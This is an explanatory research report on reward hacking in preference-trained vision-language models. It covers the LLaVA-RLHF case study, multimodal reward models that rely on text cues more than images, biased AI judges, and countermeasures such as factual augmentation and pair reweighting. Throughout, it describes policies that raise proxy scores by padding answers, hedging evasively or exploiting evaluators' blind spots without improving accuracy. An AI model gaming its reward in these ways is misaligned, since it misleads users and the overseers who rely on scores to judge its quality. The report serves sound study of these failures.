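# Reward hacking in the preference training of vision-language models: patterns and countermeasures

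## How preferences train a vision-language model, and what reward hacking means

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Developers train them first on large amounts of text and captioned images, then on example answers, and often finally on judgments about which of two answers is better. This last stage, called preference optimization, tends to make answers more useful. But the score it maximizes only approximates how good an answer is, and a model can raise that score without interpreting images or answering questions any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

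### The model before preference training

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a projection and a language model. The encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The projection converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's image encoder, a single linear layer as the projection, and Vicuna, an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

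The language side has had far more training. LLaVA, the model these researchers started from, had learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, while a large text-only instruction set of the time contained more than 100 million examples. Much of what the model predicts about a scene therefore comes from text alone, and this is called its language prior.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model an image, a question and a good answer, and adjust its parameters to make each token of that answer more probable. The resulting model can hold a conversation about a picture. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, and continue training another copy. The copy in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given an image and a question, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer.

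### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question about an image, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Sun and colleagues sampled new answers from their fine-tuned model for 10,000 conversations and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare them. They told the workers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations (statements that the image does not support) and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. The data contain only one vote per pair, with no reason given, so the next training step can pick up any feature that happens to accompany winning answers, along with their real merits.

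That step is the reward model, often a copy of the vision-language model whose last layer outputs one number, the score of the whole answer. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

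Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in score into a probability. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the predicted probability of the human verdict is 0.73 and the loss for that pair is 0.31, compared with 1.31 if it trails by one point. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a given question doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 3, for example, has no meaning on its own.

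### Reinforcement learning against the score

The policy then trains to earn a high score while staying near the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,x)\big)$$

In this formula $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $y$ is an answer that the policy itself has just produced. $D$ now supplies only images and questions. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. For an answer that the policy makes twice as probable as the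 reference model does, the penalty is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

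Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers, scores them, and compares each score with an estimate from a second network, the value model. It makes answers that score above the estimate more probable and the others less probable, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. Instead of using a value model, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

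The score can come from human votes, from another AI model that judges the answers, or from a program that checks them against a known solution. Some of the best-controlled experiments on vision-language models use automated scores like the last two. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, whatever its source. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every variant has the same weakness because each compresses a many-sided idea of a good answer into a low-dimensional signal. An automatic checker can verify the final answer exactly, but it doesn't evaluate how the model reached it.

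### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out both the reward model and the sampling. Its derivation starts from a known result: the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

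$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$ and inserting the rest into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the policy alone:

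$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, which is higher the more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs in which the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward. The original work dealt only with text. For a vision-language model, the probabilities are conditioned on the image as well as the question.

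This loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer drops faster. The lost probability moves to other answers, which can include ones that nobody compared.

### When the score and the quality part ways

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes reward hacking as behavior that maximizes the specified reward but departs from the intended objective. Showing that it has occurred requires a second measure that was not used in training. A proxy reward that keeps rising while this independent measure stalls or falls is a sign of reward hacking.

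Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward hacking in a controlled experiment with text-only models. Human votes are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs in place of a human. Smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) learned from those labels and then served as proxies for the large model in training policies. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the large model's "gold" score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

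More preference data lets a model improve further before reward hacking sets in, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), again working with text, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further divergence brings no real improvement and may make the model worse. Under this law, doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, so collecting more comparisons is a weak remedy on its own.

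An older example comes from image captioning. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) compared captioning models before and after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, an automatic score for similarity to human captions. This training used no human preferences. In one model, TopDown, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. All five models compared this way scored higher on CIDEr after reinforcement learning, but in four of them a larger share of the objects mentioned was hallucinated. The fifth improved on both measures, so raising CIDEr does not always increase hallucination.

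### A strict sense and a wider one

Formal definitions of reward hacking are narrower than everyday usage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite order. When every possible policy is allowed, almost every proxy is hackable; the exceptions are a constant reward and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Even if a proxy is hackable, a particular training run, starting from a particular model, may not lead to hacking.

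*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to the starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behavior, which rules out scores that were never sensible, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. If quality rises from 50 to 70 during training and then falls to 60 while the proxy keeps climbing, this is not hacking under the definition, because 60 is still above 50. Someone who saw only the decline from 70 to 60 would probably call it hacking.

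DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concede in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for such methods. They still found much the same curve when they trained text-only models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In runs with a large KL budget, quality peaked after only a quarter of the data.

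The cause may well differ from the one in PPO, where the policy keeps producing new answers that the reward model misjudges. In DPO, the problem is that the preference pairs leave the policy's probabilities partly undetermined. Suppose one vote prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and no judge has seen a third answer, C. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability, whether it splits all the probability between them or moves nearly all of it to C. One could fairly call this overfitting and keep "reward hacking" for cases with a scorer.

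However, DPO does optimize a score, the implicit reward, and that score can diverge from quality in the same way. In the summarization experiments, how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs had little or no relation to how good the summaries were. The 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues counts DPO among the methods that push a policy into an evaluator's blind spots. From here on, this report uses "reward hacking" in a wider sense, for any case in which training raises the score it optimizes, explicit or implicit, in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or make it worse. Used this way, the term no longer identifies the mechanism, which has to be established case by case. A hallucination alone doesn't count as reward hacking, because models hallucinate before any preference training, so the trained policy has to be compared with the reference model to see what changed.

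### The measures

Most of the independent measures count objects. CHAIR, introduced by Rohrbach and colleagues, extracts the object words from a caption, maps synonyms onto 80 object types from COCO (a large collection of labeled everyday photographs), and checks them against the labels and human captions for that image. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that refer to absent objects. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one such error. A caption that names five objects, one of them absent, has a CHAIRi of 20%. The caption "a room with a table" has a CHAIRi of zero if the image contains a table.

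CHAIRi should therefore be reported with recall, the share of the labeled objects that the caption names. The five-object caption would have higher recall than the cautious one. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that reduce hallucination while the model writes, without retraining. On one model, CHAIRs and recall had a correlation of 0.73, so captions with fewer errors generally also named fewer of the objects that were there. The metric is calculated the same way for preference-trained models, though these six methods are not preference training.

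AMBER, a benchmark from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), reports CHAIR together with a measure of recall, called Cover. It has 1,004 images with all visible objects annotated, including carpets and floors. It also reports Hal, the share of captions with any hallucinated object. Hal penalizes long captions, because a caption that names more objects has more chances to get one wrong. In the original tests, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of the objects, 67.1% against 49.4%.

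Scores from different studies may not be comparable, even when the metrics share a name. AMBER computes CHAIRi for each caption and then averages the results, whereas the COCO version pools all mentions, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). If one caption has one error in two mentions and another has none in eight, the first method gives 25% and the second 10%. AMBER also has a yes/no part, where "recall" refers to the questions whose correct answer is no, not to coverage. AMBER covers 337 objects, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), compared with COCO's 80.

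*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) argues that CHAIR favors short captions and introduces POPE, which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are common, or because they often appear alongside objects in the picture. The score is accuracy or F1, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that are right with the share of present objects it confirms. Caption length can't affect this score, but Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its own detailed description of the same picture.

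Their alternative, MMHal-Bench, has 96 open questions on topics such as counting, spatial relations and objects that don't exist, chosen because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them. GPT-4 rates each answer for hallucination using a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer, but doesn't see the image itself. On two models' answers, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination 94% of the time. The benchmark's designers warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

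General-ability tests check whether the model has kept its other abilities. MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities. MMStar covers six broad areas, from coarse perception to mathematics, and excludes questions that a model could answer from the text alone, so a strong language prior helps less.

### Four patterns

Studies of preference-trained vision-language models report four main patterns of reward hacking. A hypothetical photograph can illustrate them. It shows a kitchen table with a bowl of three green bananas and a white mug on it, and a wall clock behind it that shows ten to three. The model is asked what is on the table and what time it is.

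- **Longer answers.** "On the table sits a bowl holding three green bananas, accompanied by a white mug, which together lend the kitchen a homely feel. The clock on the wall indicates that the time is ten to three, a quiet moment in the day." The extra words add nothing that the question asked for.
- **Cautious descriptions.** "There are some items on the table, and there is a clock on the wall." Every word is true, and the reader learns almost nothing.
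- **Answers from language habits.** "A bowl of three yellow bananas and a mug of coffee. It is ten to three." Bananas are usually yellow in text, and mugs usually hold coffee.
- **Loss of general ability.** "Three green bananas in a bowl, and a white mug. It is a quarter past ten." The policy has mixed up the hands of the clock, which the reference model could read correctly.

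## LLaVA-RLHF, an early case of reward hacking in a vision-language model

In September 2023 Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF, which they described as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hoped the training would reduce hallucinations, but in early runs the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations, so they redesigned the reward. Their results cover both ordinary RLHF and the redesigned version, and show longer answers, heavy hedging and some loss of general ability.

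### The votes and the training

The team first fine-tuned LLaVA on 98,000 of its synthetic conversations and 122,000 yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions from human-annotated datasets. This data raised the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's accuracy on MMBench from 38.7% to 52.1% before any preference training.

Another 60,000 conversations were set aside, and crowdworkers compared answers for 10,000 of them, putting avoiding hallucination ahead of helpfulness. The two answers sometimes differed only slightly. One example in the workers' instructions shows a white cat on a black couch. According to its explanation, one answer wrongly places the cat's front paws under its chest, when they are in front of it. The verdict printed beside the explanation still favors that answer, presumably by mistake.

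The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learned from all these votes to produce a single score that covered both accuracy and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the policy with PPO for about 500 steps on the other 50,000 conversations and 22,000 questions with known answers, using a KL penalty with a constant $\beta$ of 0.1. They used only the first question of each conversation because later turns in these synthetic dialogues might build on earlier hallucinations.

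### Why the reward model missed hallucinations

Sun and colleagues blamed the fine-tuned model, which connected images and text poorly. A reward model that starts from it has the same weakness. If the fine-tuned model can't locate the cat's paws, the reward model probably can't either. When an annotator chooses an answer because of what it says about the paws, the reward model will then learn to favor some other feature of that answer, such as its tone or length.

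Some developers of text-only models deal with this by repeatedly collecting new votes on the policy's latest answers. The team considered that too expensive and saw no guarantee that more votes would help the reward model distinguish good answers from bad ones. They instead tried a stronger reward model with 13 billion parameters and an image resolution of 336 × 336 pixels, compared with 256 × 256 for the 7B model.

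### The 7B ablation

An ablation compares versions of a method that differ in one part, to show what that part contributes. This one used four benchmarks, all introduced earlier except LLaVA-Bench, which has 90 instructions about images. For each instruction, GPT-4 rates the model's answer and a text-only GPT-4's answer from 1 to 10. The score is the model's total rating as a percentage of the text-only GPT-4's total, so it can exceed 100. All four rows below are for a 7B policy with the full fine-tuning data.

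| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | MMBench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Ordinary RLHF with the 13B reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points, but the score on MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test, stayed the same. The MMBench score fell by more than three points, and the policy lost more general ability than the one trained with the 7B reward model. At least at this scale, a stronger reward model with better vision wasn't enough to reduce hallucination.

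The researchers think that during PPO the policy learned to increase its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. They had noticed that models write more after RLHF, and they add that users and automated judges may like the extra text, although it tends to bring more hallucinations in vision-language models. This explanation is plausible, but they report neither the length of the answers nor the reward over the course of training, so the table can't confirm it. Part of the gain on LLaVA-Bench may also come from answers that are actually more helpful. The main evidence for reward hacking is that the crowdworkers were instructed to prioritize hallucination, yet the hallucination score didn't improve.

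### Three additions to the reward

The redesigned method, Factually Augmented RLHF, gives the reward model text about the image that the policy doesn't get. This text consists of five human captions for photographs from COCO, and the annotators' written reasons for the right answer for questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset. The reward model receives it both when training on the votes and when scoring the policy. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, the policy guesses that an unclear sign advertises American fast food. A caption reads "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours", and the answer gets a reward of 0. The reward model can detect the error by comparing the answer with the caption, without reading the sign. However, captions leave out most small details, so the reward model could still miss a false statement about the cat's paws.

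The second addition applies to questions with a known answer. The paper calls it a correctness penalty, but the appendix describes a bonus of 2 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong or irrelevant one.

The third is a length penalty, equal to the answer's token count divided by the 896-token maximum and multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the type of question. The coefficient is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests for a detailed description. For complex reasoning questions it is +2.5, which turns the penalty into a small bonus. An answer of 224 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, loses 2.5 points on a general question and 10 on a description, but gains about 0.6 on a reasoning question. Incomplete answers lose a further 8 points. The idea of a length term came from *SALMON* (2023), a text-only project that lists a "length bonus" among its rewards.

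With all three additions, the LLaVA-Bench score rose slightly further, to 94.1, MMHal-Bench rose from 1.8 to 2.1, and MMBench recovered to 51.4. Sun and colleagues tested the additions only together, and the appendices contain no separate ablations, so it is unclear which of them helped. A reasonable guess is that the correctness bonus led to the recovery on MMBench, since it rewards right answers to multiple-choice questions, the kind MMBench uses. In fine-tuning, adding A-OKVQA alone had raised the MMBench score by almost ten points.

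The results by category make the role of length harder to judge. From the fine-tuned 7B model to the final one, LLaVA-Bench scores rose by about four points each for conversation and detailed description. The complex reasoning score rose from 95.0 to 109.5, and this was the only category in which the reward favored longer answers. A typical complex reasoning question, such as what a beginner skier should watch out for in the conditions shown, leaves plenty of room for general advice that has little to do with the picture.

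A side experiment suggests that even the augmented reward model had limited ability to assess training data. The team used it to discard between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's original training data and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Scores on LLaVA-Bench were between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the full data, and scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed. To explain the small effect, the researchers suggest that the reward model may not be good enough and that fine-tuning on selected answers never shows a model which of its own statements are wrong.

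### A better score with as many hallucinations

The average score on MMHal-Bench rose, but the detailed results in the appendix don't show that the redesigned reward reduced hallucination. At 7B the score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, while the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%. At 13B the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. With 96 questions, the increases in share amount to one or two answers, so the hallucination rate is best read as unchanged.

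The score can rise anyway because it also measures how informative an answer is. GPT-4 gives 0 to 2 points to answers with a hallucination and 3 to 6 to answers without one, and more informative answers score higher within each range. If the hallucination rate doesn't fall, a higher average must come from higher ratings for informativeness. The 7B gain is about 28 points in total across 96 answers, and the paper gives no margin of error.

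An uninformative answer with no errors gets 3 points, while a very informative answer with one error gets 2. This scale lets short or evasive answers score well, so Sun and colleagues recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside MMHal-Bench. The instructions to GPT-4 include a worked example about a photograph from Houston, whose location the human reference answer infers from a welcome slogan. The sample answer places the photograph at the entrance of an airport terminal and adds that the image doesn't reveal the specific location. The instructions classify this answer as free of hallucination and add that it is fine for a model to express uncertainty or fail to answer directly. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still uses this rubric and these examples, with a newer judge that, like GPT-4, doesn't see the image.

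GPT-4 may also have missed some errors. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had people check the 13B model's answers on the same benchmark and found hallucinations in 65.6% of them, compared with the 57% measured with GPT-4. They attribute GPT-4's unreliability to the incomplete text descriptions it relies on. Their result makes the smaller differences between GPT-4's scores harder to trust, but it doesn't settle whether RLHF helped, because they were presenting a competing method and didn't test the fine-tuned model from before RLHF.

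### Two showcase answers

Sun and colleagues open their paper with two answers by LLaVA-RLHF, the first to illustrate greater helpfulness and the second to illustrate less hallucination. The ablation changes how both answers can be interpreted.

The first question is where the Houston photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The fine-tuned model gives the same answer in eight words, while LLaVA-RLHF uses 59. Its answer places the scene in a baggage claim area, then in the lobby of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and describes a large sign showing the airport's name. It ends by listing people, handbags and suitcases as further evidence of an airport. Houston has two major airports, and the slogan doesn't identify which one this is. The specific airport may be correct, but nothing in the reference answer supports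 it, and a language prior that links Houston with its largest airport would produce the same name. A reader who can't see the photograph would find the longer answer more convincing.

The second example asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, and the reference answer is that nobody is riding it. The fine-tuned model answers that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF's 82-word answer says that the image doesn't give enough information, mentions that the motorcycle is parked, goes through the possible genders of "the rider" and warns against judging gender from appearance. This is better because it no longer makes up a male rider. But it never says that there is no rider, and most of it discusses a person who isn't there. Crowdworkers following their instructions would rightly prefer it to the fine-tuned model's answer.

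Two chosen examples can't show how common such answers are. Yu and colleagues give another from their own tests of LLaVA-RLHF, which had been trained with the length penalty. They asked when a photograph of a kitchen was taken, and the model took three paragraphs to answer that it was daytime. One paragraph argued that the bottles, cups and bowls pointed to daytime because people prepare more meals then.

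The 7B model also became more reluctant to answer yes on POPE after Factually Augmented RLHF, without becoming more accurate overall. Half of the correct answers on POPE are yes. The share of yes answers fell from 47.1% in the fine-tuned model to 41.8% after Factually Augmented RLHF, while average accuracy stayed at about 83%. These figures imply that the model wrongly confirmed about 9% of absent objects, down from 14%, but recognized only about 75% of the objects that were present, down from 80%. The table above shows no fall in the POPE score after ordinary RLHF, so this caution may have come with the redesigned reward.

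### General ability at 7B and 13B

The final 7B model scored 51.4 on MMBench, slightly below the fine-tuned model's 52.1, while the 13B model improved from 57.5 to 60.1. Sun and colleagues compare the small loss to the "alignment tax" in text-only models, a decline in other abilities after preference training. They expected larger models not to show this decline. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the ablation didn't include ordinary RLHF at 13B, so it is unknown whether the larger policy would have done as well without the additions.

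The 7B model lost more on other tests. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) tested the released models from before and after RLHF. On MME, a broad set of yes/no questions about images, the perception score fell from 1315.7 to 1203.3, while the cognition score rose from 260.0 to 273.2. On MMMU, which has exam questions with images, the score fell from 33.1 to 30.6. The model's rating for resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers also fell, from 4.86 to 3.54.

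Larger models seem to hack their rewards less often, but they still do so. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this when comparing models with 2 to 32 billion parameters under several reward designs.

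## What multimodal reward models reward besides accuracy

In LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model probably couldn't detect many of the details that decided the preference votes. A multimodal reward model can also fit its training data while making little use of the image, because the wording of the two answers in a preference pair often reveals which one won. Such a model's scores become unreliable once the wording changes, as it may when a policy starts producing new answers.

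### Predicting the votes without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Devil Is in the Details* by removing the images from three sets of preference pairs. The sets cover similar tasks but were built differently. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each question. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected version became the chosen answer. For POVID, GPT-4V added hallucinations to good answers to make the rejected ones.

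On each set, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model and a text-only one, both from the same starting weights of InternVL2, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The ordinary models reached 87.1% on VLFeedback, 100% on POVID and 87.0% on RLHF-V, while the text-only models reached 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%. When the researchers removed the images only at test time, the ordinary models lost 2.8 points on average, so they had learned to rely mostly on text despite training with images.

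Some of this text-only success is legitimate, because a model can reject an incoherent answer without seeing the picture. But a text-only model can't check whether a photograph shows four planes or six, so a score of 99.5% on POVID suggests that the rejected answers are recognizable by their wording.

### When the text cues change

The researchers then tested each reward model on the two sets it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 91.4% on pairs from the same set as the model's training data. The POVID model, perfect on its own data, scored 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. More data of the same kind hardly helped. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two sets, and one trained on all 79,000 averaged 79.3%.

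Different annotation standards could also cause such a drop. To isolate the role of text, Li, Wen and colleagues used the text-only model to divide each unfamiliar test set into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked incorrectly. The ordinary model, which also received the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group, with a range of 14.2 to 57.5 points. They call this gap Shortcut-Failure Degradation. It may overstate the reliance on text, because the second group probably also contains more mislabeled or difficult pairs.

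### Reweighting the pairs

Their remedy trains the two reward models side by side and uses the text-only one to decide how much each pair counts. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ are the Bradley–Terry losses of the text-only and the ordinary model on that pair. Suppose both models put the chosen answer one point ahead. Both losses are 0.31 and the weight is 0.5. If the text-only model instead puts it one point behind, its loss is 1.31 and the weight rises to 0.81. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the text doesn't settle. The text-only model is no longer needed afterwards.

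In the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on unfamiliar sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar sets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method narrowed the gap between them from 23.3 points to 11.7 but did not close it. The versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar sets.

The team used these reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The team didn't train a policy against them. InternVL2 wrote 64 answers per question, and GPT-4o rated the selected answers. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognition, reading text and knowledge in combination. For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o also received the image. Each cell shows the result for the ordinary reward model first and the reweighted one second.

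| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. In three of them, the ordinary reward model picked worse answers than the policy gave without selection, though in one of the three the difference was only 0.2 points.

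### Where the cues come from

Length is the most obvious cue. The chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers learned from RLHF-V fails on POVID. Yet when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models lost little accuracy. In POVID, the added hallucinations often include details the question didn't ask for, and the reward models learned to penalize such details whether or not they were true.

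What a reward model learns also depends on which models wrote the answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that in MM-RLHF, a dataset with human rankings, the chosen answers often come from the stronger models, so style predicts which answer was chosen. They built their own pairs by having a single model write all the candidate answers to a question. A reward model trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF's own benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. When trained on 50,000 of the new pairs, it scored 77.1% and 75.9%, respectively.

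AI judges, which now supply many of the labels, can add their own bias by giving too little weight to the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) asked 26 models to score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one. As a share of the largest possible drop, GPT-5.1's scores fell by only 19% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's by 8%. GPT-5.1's scores fell by only 30% even with an unrelated photograph, so its small drop with the black image probably wasn't just leniency when there was nothing to see. Gemini-3-Pro's scores fell by 91% with the black image and 96% with the unrelated photograph, so not all judges have this weakness.

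Better visual perception alone wouldn't make multimodal judges penalize every visual error. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced errors into the visual details of correct answers and left the reasoning intact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of pairs. In about half of these cases, it identified the visual detail correctly when asked directly, but still didn't mark down the answer that got it wrong.

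### Rejected answers made by editing

A model can't use style to tell a rejected answer from the chosen one if the two differ only in a visual fact. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) built 30,000 such pairs from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. Given the question, the correct answer and instructions for the type of task, such as counting or spatial relations, GPT-4o changed only the relevant words. For example, it changed "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image." The researchers kept a list of overused substitutions so that GPT-4o wouldn't repeat them. People checked 500 of the pairs and found that 97% met the criteria.

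The two answers in each pair differ by 6 word edits on average, compared with 30 in POVID and 62 in RLAIF-V, another machine-made set. Their lengths differ by 3 tokens on average, compared with 16 in POVID and 15 in RLAIF-V. However, the rejected answer is longer in 79% of pairs, usually by about one token, so a rule that always prefers the shorter answer would be right almost four times out of five.

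Reward models can pick up very small cues, possibly even a difference of one token. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of frozen Qwen3-VL models, using captions with one altered fact, among other edits. Two thirds of the pairs matched exactly in length, and in the rest the altered caption was about 5% shorter. On a benchmark's safety and bias questions, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to length, which correlated with the reward in opposite directions in the two versions.

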